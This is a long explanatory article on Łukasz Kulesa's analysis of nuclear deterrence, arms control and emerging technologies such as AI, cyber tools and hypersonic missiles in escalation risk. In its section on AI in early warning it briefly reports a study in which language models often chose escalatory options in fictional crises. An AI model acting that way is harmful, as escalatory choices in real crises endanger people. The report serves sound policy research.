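# Łukasz Kulesa on emerging technologies, nuclear deterrence and arms control

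## Kulesa's career and the ideas behind his analysis

Łukasz Kulesa is a Polish security analyst who works on nuclear deterrence, arms control, NATO and Russian security policy. He is Deputy Head of Research at the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) in Warsaw. He treats emerging technologies as one of several factors that complicate an older problem, which is how nuclear-armed rivals can keep a crisis from turning into a war. These are new technologies with military uses, such as artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, cyber tools and hypersonic missiles. He is not an AI specialist, and his short remarks on AI rely on concepts that mostly date from the Cold War.

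Kulesa studied law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and took a master's degree in international relations and European studies at the Central European University in Budapest. He joined PISM as an analyst in 2003. According to an early biography from ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament and conflict, he coordinated the institute's International Security Project from 2005 to 2008 and became acting head of its research office in September 2008. From 2010 to 2012 he was deputy director of the strategic analyses department at Poland's National Security Bureau, which supports the Polish president on security and defence. According to an older profile from the European Leadership Network (ELN), he also headed PISM's project on non-proliferation and arms control. He was research director at ELN, a London think tank, from 2014 to 2019.

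After the ELN, Kulesa returned to PISM, then moved to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, to direct its Proliferation and Nuclear Policy group. RUSI's *Tom Plant* shows that an earlier director left the post in January 2022, and RUSI's *Global race for nuclear weapons at record high, warns UN* (2024) reproduces a Financial Times quotation from Kulesa as director on 26 August 2024, so he took over between those dates. He held the post until December 2025, according to RUSI's *Lukasz Kulesa*. The European Leadership Network's current profile, *Łukasz Kulesa*, lists him at PISM again and as a Senior Associate Fellow of the ELN.

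### Deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it expect more harm than benefit from attacking. A state can threaten to retaliate, which analysts call deterrence by punishment, or arrange its defences so that an attack would probably fail, which they call deterrence by denial. Both methods depend on the opponent believing that the state would retaliate or that its defences would work.

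Kulesa gives his fullest account of what nuclear weapons add in *Reducing Global Reliance on Nuclear Deterrence*, a RUSI paper he wrote late in 2025. He describes their core function as deterring a nuclear attack and safeguarding the survival of the state. Their secondary functions vary by country and include deterring chemical, biological and large conventional attacks, protecting allies against non-nuclear attack, and, if deterrence fails, limiting the damage or ending the war on acceptable terms. He writes that nuclear-armed states see no substitute for their weapons in the core role, but that other forces could take over some of the secondary ones.

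His argument for substitution depends on credibility. If a single chemical attack causes few casualties, a threat to answer it with a nuclear weapon is so disproportionate that an opponent may well not believe it. A threat to strike the unit responsible, or the commanders above it, is smaller but easier to believe. Kulesa also cites the warning of "catastrophic consequences" that the United States reportedly gave Russia in late 2022, when it feared that Russia might use a low-yield nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Observers broadly took this to mean an overwhelming conventional response, and he treats the episode as a case of conventional forces helping to deter limited nuclear use. The episode is suggestive evidence at best, because outsiders do not know whether Moscow would have used such a weapon without the warning.

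Extended deterrence is a promise by a nuclear-armed state to deter attacks on its allies. The United States and Britain make this promise to other NATO members, and Russia makes it to Belarus and its other treaty allies. The promise is harder to make credible than a promise to defend oneself, because the guarantor risks its own cities to protect an ally's. Both the adversary and the ally must believe it, and an ally that doesn't may consider acquiring its own nuclear weapons. Kulesa therefore holds that a guarantor would have to compensate for any narrowing of the nuclear role inside an alliance, for example with stronger conventional forces stationed forward or joint investment in non-nuclear weapons.

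### Arms control and stability

Kulesa draws on Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) for his understanding of arms control. They defined it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to make war less likely, limit its extent and violence if it comes, or lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. In *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control and Its Impact on European Security* (2020), Kulesa writes that this definition neatly captures what the United States and the Soviet Union were doing during the Cold War.

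The definition covers any form of military cooperation, so an informal promise of restraint or a hotline between capitals can count as well as a treaty. It assumes that the parties remain potential enemies and, unlike disarmament, does not require them to own fewer weapons. Kulesa writes that arms control's part in ending the Cold War may have been overestimated, since it served mainly to fit the two arsenals to their missions rather than to shrink them. He calls its contribution to preventing nuclear war "incontestable", which is a strong word for a counterfactual claim. The paper supports the claim with the sequence of agreements and does not test what would have happened without them.

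The agreements were meant to protect strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons.

Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first or to escalate once a confrontation has begun. The logic predates Kulesa. In a hypothetical case, two rivals each have ten missiles at sites the other can see. Every missile carries two warheads, and one warhead is enough to destroy one missile on the ground. The side that fires first can destroy all ten of its rival's missiles with five of its own and still have five left, so a side that waits may have nothing to fire back.

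Neither government wants a war. Suppose that each counts continued peace as no loss, a war in which it fires first as a loss of 20, and a war in which its rival fires first as a loss of 100. If a government puts the probability that its rival is about to fire at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p* and firing has a loss of 20, so firing looks better once *p* exceeds one in five. The rival can make the same calculation and knows that the first government is making it too, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. In a tense week, a false radar reading might be enough to make one of them fire.

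If the same missiles are on submarines that neither side can find, a first strike no longer disarms anybody. The victim fires back, and the attacker also loses 100. The expected loss from waiting is still 100*p*, which is less than 100 unless the attack is certain, so there is no longer a reason to go first, even with the same number of warheads. Kulesa's RUSI paper follows the same reasoning in describing an arsenal confined to the core role, which would favour forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, such as missile-carrying submarines, and would do without low-yield and short-range nuclear weapons.

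Arms race stability concerns incentives in peacetime. If one rival starts to build defences that could stop most of the missiles fired back at it, the other has to worry that its retaliation will no longer work, and the obvious remedy is to buy more missiles. Kulesa describes the danger as one side seeking or achieving a breakthrough in the number or quality of its weapons, to which the other will inevitably react. Agreed limits and inspections help because a government that knows roughly what its rival will own in five years does not have to build for the worst case. In Kulesa's account, US–Russian limits also helped Britain and France plan their own much smaller arsenals with some confidence, because the limits made a rapid increase in Russian nuclear forces unlikely.

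### The agreements

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at PISM, and Kulesa explain in *Dilemmas of Arms Control* (2020) that governments considered these missiles destabilising because they could quickly hit capitals, command centres, air bases and nuclear storage sites. The ban applied to both nuclear and conventional missiles, which made compliance easier to check. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, shorter-range missiles or intercontinental ones. The treaty ended in August 2019.

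New START, which the United States and Russia signed in Prague in April 2010, limited the long-range nuclear forces that the INF Treaty did not cover. It allowed each side up to 1,550 warheads on deployed strategic delivery vehicles, counting each nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead. Each side could deploy up to 700 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers in total, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and the two governments exchanged data on their forces. The limits did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, a large part of the Russian arsenal. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021, and it expired at midnight on 4 February 2026, as the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) recounts.

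The other three agreements concern conventional forces in Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Under the Vienna Document, a package of confidence-building measures, states tell one another about their forces and give notice of large exercises, but accept no such caps. RUSI's *The Future of the Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*, by Ed Arnold and Darya Dolzikova, dates the document to 1990, with updates in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The Treaty on Open Skies, from 1992, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and Russia has used it to fly over Estonia.

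Kacprzyk and Kulesa point out that neither the five agreements nor any other arms control or information-sharing agreement covered naval forces or short-range ballistic and cruise missiles, both of which matter a good deal to countries that border Russia.

### His writings and the place of AI in them

Kulesa's subjects have changed with events. In the 2000s he wrote about Iran's nuclear programme, missile defence and Poland's part in Iraq, and in March 2009 PISM published his case for removing American nuclear weapons from Europe while keeping NATO a nuclear alliance. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he turned to the risk of a clash between Russia and NATO. His papers from those years listed on European Sources Online include one from August 2015, with Ian Kearns, on whether the two sides' military exercises were making war more likely, and one from February 2016 on the risks of their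 new military postures.

The end of the INF Treaty prompted several publications in 2020. Besides the two studies already named, these were a policy paper by Kacprzyk, Kulesa and Piotrowski (2020), in *NATO Deterrence and Arms Control Policy in a World without the INF Treaty*, and a chapter on missile restraint in Europe for the *Riga Dialogue 2020 Papers*, edited by Spruds and Bukovskis.

The late-2025 paper on reducing reliance on nuclear weapons is the main publication of his years at RUSI. It came out of a joint project with the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, which held three online working groups between 2023 and 2025 and a conference in Hiroshima in June 2024. The participants were non-governmental experts from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, from countries under an American nuclear guarantee, and from the Middle East. They discussed the role of nuclear weapons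 in each region and what might replace them. RUSI also listed him among the experts on its project *Deterrence and Risk in the New Nuclear Age*. In its description of the project, RUSI includes developments in strategic technologies among the long-term trends behind the growing relevance of nuclear weapons.

Much of his other recent work is co-written. While at RUSI he worked with Kühn, Fayet and colleagues (2025) on a publication about European nuclear policy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He and ten others wrote *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which assesses Europe's nuclear options. He also wrote an article with Monika Sus for the *Nonproliferation Review*. Sus draws on it for the Polish debate about hosting American nuclear weapons in *Poland's push for NATO nuclear sharing is response to Russian aggression*. In April 2026 the ELN published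 his commentary on Poland and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Both of the longer studies from 2020 mention AI briefly. *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control* does so in four sentences across two of its eight parts, one on the causes of the crisis and the other on what might replace the old treaties. A few more lines concern autonomous weapons, including a suggestion that European Union states could take the lead on banning lethal ones. *Dilemmas of Arms Control* has more on AI, in a subsection of under two pages on emerging technologies. There, Kacprzyk and Kulesa jointly weigh AI's military uses for Poland and the Baltic states against its dangers in a crisis, then take autonomous weapons as a worked example.

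These passages predate ChatGPT and the systems that followed it. They cover the use of AI in early warning, intelligence analysis, crisis decision-making and the control of weapons. The late-2025 RUSI paper does not discuss AI, even where it lists newer capabilities that might take over some nuclear roles: long-range missiles and attack drones, cyber operations, space and counter-space systems, and air and missile defence. It is unclear whether Kulesa has written about AI at greater length elsewhere since 2020, in English or in Polish.

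## How AI and other new technologies affect the risk of nuclear escalation

In *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control*, Kulesa warns of a growing danger that a conventional or cyber conflict will turn nuclear accidentally or inadvertently. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not foresee that its rival will treat the act as crossing a nuclear threshold. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) draw the same distinction in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), and add deliberate escalation, which a state intends.

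Kulesa names the technologies in a few lines and describes them as developments that arms control has failed to keep up with. He does not explain how each might lead to nuclear use, so most of the detailed reasoning on this comes from other researchers.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear forces, warning and command

A nuclear arsenal depends on a network that carries data from satellites and radars to commanders, connects commanders to the political leader, and carries the leader's order to the crews. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls this network nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and explains that its cybersecurity matters more as states digitize it. Kulesa worries that offensive cyber tools raise doubts about whether nuclear forces, early warning and command systems would survive an attack. An intruder might blind a radar, make it show an attack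 that is not happening, or delay an order.

Suppose that engineers find foreign code in a warning network during a crisis. Code that copies data may get in by the same route as code that could shut the network down, and it might take days to tell which they have found. The intruder may only have wanted to know whether its rival was preparing to launch. But the victim has to consider that it may be about to lose the ability to order retaliation, which gives it a reason to act while its orders still get through. It could instead let local commanders launch on their own authority. They could then retaliate even if communications were cut, but an unauthorised launch would be more likely.

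When Kulesa wrote, US policy allowed for nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", a phrase the arms control project Deep Cuts quotes from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. These circumstances could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, or on their command and warning systems. This threat may deter sabotage, but a government that believes it is only spying may not realise that the threat applies to it.

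The evidence for this route is thin. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, calls existing understanding of when cyber operations cause nuclear instability "inchoate at best and misguided at worst". Schneider finds that relying on a few central nodes for command or data processing makes a network more efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study, links cyber exploits (ways into a system) to inadvertent nuclear use, and cyber vulnerabilities to accidental use. Wargames can show that players' reasoning leads to such dangers, but they provide little evidence of how often the same would happen with real governments.

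### Precision weapons and missile defence

Kulesa's list of neglected advances begins with long-range conventional precision weapons and missile defences. Together they might achieve what once required a nuclear first strike. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 nuclear missiles and its rival has 15 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. If the state fires all its missiles, 85 get through. But if the rival first destroys 80 of them with conventional weapons, the interceptors can stop 15 of the remaining 20, and only 5 get through.

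A country may buy precision weapons to destroy air defences and interceptors to protect its cities, but its rival will focus on their combined ability to destroy nuclear forces and intercept any surviving missiles fired in retaliation. Kulesa writes that other countries could regard an advance in missile defence as destabilising and feel forced to take nuclear countermeasures. These would add to the arms race in peacetime. In a crisis, those countries might also disperse their launchers or prepare to fire on warning of an attack, and their opponent could easily mistake either step for preparation to strike first.

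An attacker has to find its opponent's nuclear forces before it can destroy them, and research published by SIPRI argues that AI-enhanced surveillance and targeting could help it locate the mobile missiles, submarines and command posts the opponent needs to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) doubts that this will be enough in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024, he points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take very many sensors.

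Chernavskikh and Palayer partly agree. They expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, but smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. If they are right, AI poses little immediate threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. Moscow may believe otherwise, though, and would base its decisions in a crisis on that belief.

### Entanglement

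Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or their support systems, so that an attack on one can threaten the other. SIPRI's examples include US satellites that detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which fire short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

Kulesa refers readers to *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, which identifies two mechanisms. In the first, "misinterpreted warning", one side disables a satellite to weaken its enemy's defences against conventional missiles, and the enemy mistakes the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. In the second, the "damage-limitation window", the enemy does not expect an immediate nuclear attack, but fears that without its satellites it could not limit the damage from a later one, for instance by intercepting missiles.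 It therefore has a reason to act while it still can. In both cases, nuclear escalation could follow even though the attacker had used no nuclear weapons and had hit only what its generals considered a conventional target.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence against the claim that hitting entangled targets leads quickly to nuclear war. Van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, in *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), note that Russia used dual-capable systems against Ukraine from the same locations as its nuclear arsenal. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine gives more weight to attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, as a condition for nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to Ukraine's strikes with nuclear weapons.

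Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers is weaker evidence about a war between Russia and NATO. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not mistake such an attack for the first stage of a Ukrainian nuclear strike, but it could make that mistake about an attack by the United States. The European Leadership Network's *Envisioning a Russia-NATO Conflict* (2018), published while Kulesa was the network's research director, judged such a war unlikely and avoidable, but rated the prospects of controlling escalation once it had begun as "disturbingly small". That judgement draws on a workshop of analysts and former officials, since nobody has fought such a war.

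### Shorter warning time

Kacprzyk and Kulesa write that hypersonic missiles could make a NATO–Russia crisis more dangerous by leaving less time for warning and decisions. These missiles combine the speed of ballistic missiles with the manoeuvrability and stealth of cruise missiles. The type of launcher also affects the risk, because mobile launchers on land are harder to find and destroy than ships and aircraft. A state can therefore keep them within range of their targets more safely and fire them with less warning.

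A simple calculation, which is not Kulesa's, illustrates the size of the effect. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to reach a target 500 km away. A weapon flying at 1,700 metres per second, roughly five times the speed of sound, takes 294 seconds, or about 5 minutes. If the defender needs one minute to detect the launch, two to rule out a false alarm and one to reach the person who decides, that person has about 29 minutes left in the first case and less than one minute in the second.

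| | Cruise missile, 250 m/s | Faster weapon, 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 33 min 20 s | 4 min 54 s |
| Detection, checking and contact | 4 min | 4 min |
| Time left to decide | 29 min 20 s | 54 s |
| Time left if detection and checking take 2 min less | 31 min 20 s | 2 min 54 s |

A leader with 29 minutes can ask for a second sensor reading, call the other capital or wait, but one with 54 seconds can do little more than approve a prepared plan. A government that expects to have so little time may decide in advance to launch on warning, or authorize lower-ranking officers to respond.

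The figures overstate the warning time for a cruise missile because they assume that the defender detects it at launch. Cruise missiles can fly low enough to stay below a radar's horizon. If a ground radar first detects one at 40 km, only 160 seconds of flight remain, which is less warning than the faster weapon gives if satellites detect it at launch. Warning time therefore depends on the defender's sensors as well as the missile's speed.

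Speed also weakens Horowitz's point about mobile launchers. A launcher driving at 40 km/h travels about 22 km during the cruise missile's flight but only about 3 km during the faster weapon's, although the attacker would still have to find the launcher first.

Over longer distances the defender has more time. After Russia fired its Oreshnik intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, the Russian state outlet RT showed flight times of 12 minutes to Warsaw, 15 to Berlin and 20 to London and Paris, Dixon reported in *What Vladimir Putin's nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile means for NATO security*. RT was broadcasting propaganda, so these are rough figures at best. On the assumptions in the table, Polish leaders would have eight minutes to decide. Russia notified the United States of the Oreshnik launch, and PISM took the notification as a sign that Moscow wanted to avoid unintended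 escalation. Such a notification can do more than a faster radar to stop a government from misreading a launch, if that government believes it.

### AI in early warning and nuclear command

Kacprzyk and Kulesa see real benefits in AI: better early warning, faster gathering and analysis of intelligence, and quicker decisions in a crisis or war. As the last row of the table shows, if AI took two minutes off detection and checking, the time left to decide about the faster weapon would rise from 54 seconds to almost three minutes. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, sees some benefit in using AI cautiously to collect intelligence and follow events, but also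 significant risks.

The benefit of faster decision-making depends on how governments use the time saved. Leaders who use it to check a warning are more likely to catch a false alarm, but if commanders treat the faster system as a reason to respond sooner, nobody gains time to think. Kacprzyk and Kulesa list faster decision-making among AI's advantages and do not directly address this conflict.

They do warn of the danger of "outsourcing" decisions or combat to AI-enabled autonomous systems, but only in a single phrase. The clearest nuclear example of outsourced combat is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Kacprzyk and Kulesa's proposed limits on autonomous weapons concern conventional combat. Decisions could pass to AI more gradually. A government can keep a human in charge of the launch order while software selects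 and summarises the signals that person sees and recommends a response.

This gradual shift is the main concern of SIPRI's researchers, who address AI and nuclear risk directly and do not discuss Kulesa. They argue that AI threatens human control mainly by making it harder for people to exercise judgement, and less by removing them from decisions. An officer who has only minutes to respond and cannot see how a system reached its conclusion will find that conclusion hard to challenge. They also say that AI software may predict very well where a ballistic missile will land, because physics governs its path. It is much less reliable at inferring whether a government means to attack, which is often what a leader most needs to know.

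Psychologists have measured the tendency to trust machines too much, which they call automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Their task, watching instruments for a rare event, is close to that of a nuclear warning crew, although the participants were not nuclear officers.

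Early warning is an especially hard task for machine learning because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on and must use simulated ones. An adversary may also try to hack or deceive the system. Horowitz recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose warning system showed incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

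A hypothetical example illustrates why such a judgement is hard to automate. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. If AI then cuts false alarms to a tenth, that figure rises to 99%, so the false alarms that remain are harder to dismiss. A cyber intrusion or a blinded satellite would also make an alarm more credible, because it would raise the estimated chance of an attack beforehand.

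Horowitz accepts these dangers, but thinks that many pessimistic arguments assume governments will behave badly. He argues that militaries want systems that work and test them strictly, and that leaders have little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war because they want to keep control over escalation. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over such decisions. These statements are reassuring about launch orders, but less so about the advice that comes before an order, because a human can be present and still defer to the software.

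Horowitz tries to reconcile the two positions by looking at how trust in a technology changes. Early on, users expect too much of it and overlook its errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. He also concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the dispute, because militaries have only begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems.

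Experiments with language models do not settle the question either. SIPRI cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which the models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, and playing a head of government is a different task from sorting radar data.

Kacprzyk and Kulesa wrote in 2020 that the usefulness of most new technologies for military operations, deterrence and coercion was highly uncertain, partly because states and companies conceal what they are developing. They added that governments and militaries find the possible advantages hard to turn down. Advances in AI since then have removed much of the doubt about whether it can analyse large amounts of data quickly, but not about how a warning crew would use it during a real nuclear alert.

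Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate to take the greatest risks with AI, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Russia does not fit this pattern well, since it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and is still developing Poseidon. He attributes this to Moscow's view that its conventional forces are inferior to those of the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

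## Why European arms control eroded and how new technologies could be limited

Kulesa had studied the decline of European arms control for years before he wrote about AI or hypersonic missiles. He first described failures involving older weapons, mainly tanks and artillery, and rules meant to make a surprise attack in Europe harder.

### Conventional arms control in the Ukraine crisis

His main account of these failures is *The Role of Arms Control in Future European Security*, an article dated 2014 that covers events up to early 2015. It opens with Russia's departure in March 2015 from the Joint Consultative Group, the body that handled disputes under the CFE Treaty. The departure changed little in practice, because Russia had suspended the treaty in 2007 and NATO members had stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011.

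The CFE treaty had once worked well. Its members destroyed some 60,000 tanks, armoured vehicles, guns, aircraft and helicopters, and inspectors verified this. A large surprise attack began to seem very unlikely, so most European governments cut defence spending and reorganised their armies for missions abroad. According to Kulesa, they then lost interest in the treaty for its own sake and began using it as leverage in other disputes. NATO countries would not ratify the 1999 update until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained of unequal treatment while keeping forces in both countries without their consent, in breach of the treaty.

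The seizure of Crimea tested what was left of European arms control, chiefly the Vienna Document. In late February 2014 Russia massed troops in its western and central military districts and reported a snap exercise involving 38,000 of them. Because the exercise was officially unplanned, Russia did not have to announce it in advance or invite observers. Kulesa thinks it most likely hid the movement of special forces into Crimea. Other countries could make only three inspections and two evaluation visits in Russia each year, and they had used four of the five before the build-up began. Ukrainian officers did inspect an area around Belgorod and Kursk in March, where, according to Kyiv, they found three airborne battalions away from their usual bases. Diplomats met three times in April to discuss Russia's unusual military activity, but Russia stayed away and the meetings led to no action.

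Kulesa concludes that the procedures had "little or no restraining effect" on events. His evidence shows that the rules failed to stop Russia, but it is less clear that better rules would have stopped it. More inspections might have exposed the build-up sooner, but a government that has decided to seize territory may accept being exposed. Kulesa partly recognises this problem. He writes that arms control can do little against small or disguised forces, and that it will work only if both sides first accept that they could end up in a war neither wants. The one "undisputed success" he identifies is the regional agreement in the Western Balkans, whose members destroyed more than 8,900 heavy weapons, but they had already stopped fighting when they signed it.

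Kulesa proposed lower thresholds for announcing exercises, longer visits, larger inspection quotas and reporting on drones, missiles and naval forces. In the longer term, he wanted binding limits on heavy weapons in particular areas. Little of this happened. By April 2020, Kacprzyk and Kulesa report, the Vienna Document had not changed since 2011 and Russia was exploiting its thresholds, which let a state hold major exercises just below the size that requires notice. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. Russia completed its withdrawal from the CFE in November 2023, and NATO members responded by suspending their participation.

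### Three causes

In his January 2020 paper on nuclear arms control, Kulesa gives political, structural and technological causes for the crisis in arms control. Politically, governments had valued it less and less since the mid-1990s. It was no longer central to US–Russian relations and had never mattered much between the United States and China, so when disputes grew, governments strengthened deterrence instead of seeking restraint. Russia's attack on Ukraine and its treaty violations worsened the crisis.

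Arms control had a structural problem because Washington and Moscow remained attached to a model they had designed in the 1960s and 1970s for two rivals with similar long-range nuclear forces. They had no easy way to add other countries or other kinds of weapon, and there was no forum where all the nuclear-armed states could negotiate.

Kulesa calls technology "perhaps the most crucial" part of the arms control crisis. Cold War negotiators adjusted their agenda as new weapons appeared, including missiles with several independently aimed warheads and intermediate-range weapons that could reach Soviet or American territory. Their successors did not do the same for newer technologies, including possible weapons in space, and had not yet brought AI-enabled and fully autonomous weapons into any agreement.

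Politics explains how the treaties ended better than technology does. The CFE broke down over troops in Georgia and Moldova. The INF Treaty collapsed over a Russian cruise missile that analysts believe was a modified naval missile, not a major technological advance. Kulesa writes that states would have explored military uses of AI and autonomous systems whatever the condition of arms control. Technology has more to do with why a replacement is so hard to write, because a treaty that covers only long-range nuclear missiles now leaves out many of the weapons that might threaten them.

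### Five possible futures

Kulesa then describes five directions for nuclear arms control. The simplest was to extend New START and negotiate a similar successor. President Obama had suggested in 2013 that both sides cut their strategic warheads by a third, which would have lowered the limit from 1,550 to about 1,030. A successor could also have preserved the inspections. But a treaty covering the same weapons would still omit Russia's tactical nuclear arsenal and most of the technologies that worried him.

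A broader treaty could fill some of those gaps. It might set one ceiling for all the two countries' warheads, strategic or not, cover some precision weapons and limit missile defence. It might also include China, as the first Trump administration wanted. But Russia and China would be hard to persuade. Kacprzyk and Kulesa note that Russia rejected deeper cuts in 2013 and that China refused to join because its arsenal was much smaller. They warn that such ambitious proposals can make Washington look as if it is deliberately asking for more than the others will accept.

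If the treaties lapsed, Kulesa did not expect an immediate arms race. New weapons are expensive, and he thought that the United States and Russia would probably keep their existing forces at first and that China was unlikely to race for parity. The risks would grow over time as officials and officers from the two sides met less often, knew less about each other's forces and planned for the worst. Either side might then deploy new combinations of nuclear and conventional weapons.

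Governments could also restrain themselves without treaties, through parallel declarations, codes of conduct, crisis hotlines and regular talks. These measures need no ratification, so governments could adopt them quickly, and they could cover more countries and more kinds of weapon. The best precedent is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, in which American, Soviet and Russian leaders promised to withdraw or eliminate many short-range nuclear weapons. These leaders removed large numbers of warheads from Europe, but because there were no inspections, nobody can be sure that Russia kept all its promises. Kulesa considers such arrangements fragile because they rely on personal trust between leaders and may not survive a change of government.

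The most ambitious possibility is a new arms control agenda that covers any capability able to upset strategic stability. Kulesa lists autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons, military AI, missile defence, long-range precision weapons, space-based weapons and cyberattacks on certain targets. He expects separate agreements, each among the countries that have a particular capability or want to limit it, with different obligations and unequal ceilings where necessary. This approach comes closest to addressing the problem he describes, but it requires governments to agree on which weapons count as strategic, and their views differ by region. Washington regards a missile with a range of 400 km as a battlefield weapon, for example, but such a missile can reach the seat of government in a Baltic state.

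### The treaties by December 2026

Events matched the first future until New START expired in February 2026, and then the third. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor and rejected Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

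The two sides may have briefly observed some informal restraint. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. When the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused dialogue under current conditions. If the deal existed, it produced no negotiations, and its short life is consistent with Kulesa's view that such arrangements are fragile.

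China's position has moved slightly. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Kimball notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

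China's smaller arsenal helps explain its reluctance. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would preserve that ratio of about eight to one. An equal ceiling at China's level would force the United States and Russia to give up nearly 90% of their warheads, while a ceiling at their level would let China expand eightfold. Any three-way treaty would probably need the unequal ceilings that Kulesa suggests for his new agenda.

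Kulesa's forecast for a world without treaties has held up only in part. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since he wrote, although it is still far from parity. It is too early to judge whether the United States and Russia will keep their forces near the old limits, because inspections have stopped and the treaty ended only ten months ago.

### Why AI and cyber tools are hard to limit

Kulesa thinks that binding agreements on hypersonic missiles or missile defence might be possible even without a nuclear treaty. Hypersonic missiles have launchers, factories and test ranges, so they would fit into familiar kinds of treaties. He is more doubtful about AI and cyber tools, writing that states may be unable to agree on verifiable limits, either because of the nature of these capabilities or because they want to protect an advantage. Kacprzyk and Kulesa are firmer about cyberspace, where they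 say that numerical limits and physical inspection "simply cannot be applied".

They do not explain why, but a comparison with New START makes the problem clearer. Under that treaty, an inspector could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The missile could not be copied overnight, and showing it to the inspector did not make it useless. A country can copy software in seconds and store it anywhere, so a limit of 100 copies would be meaningless, and showing the software to an inspector could make it useless. An inspector who approves a targeting program also cannot know what a later update will make it do. The same AI system might sort satellite images for a disaster agency or for a missile force.

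Inspecting a cyber weapon can make it useless, because it usually depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed. If one government showed its cyber weapons to another, the second would repair the flaws. No state will accept such an inspection unless it is willing to lose the weapon.

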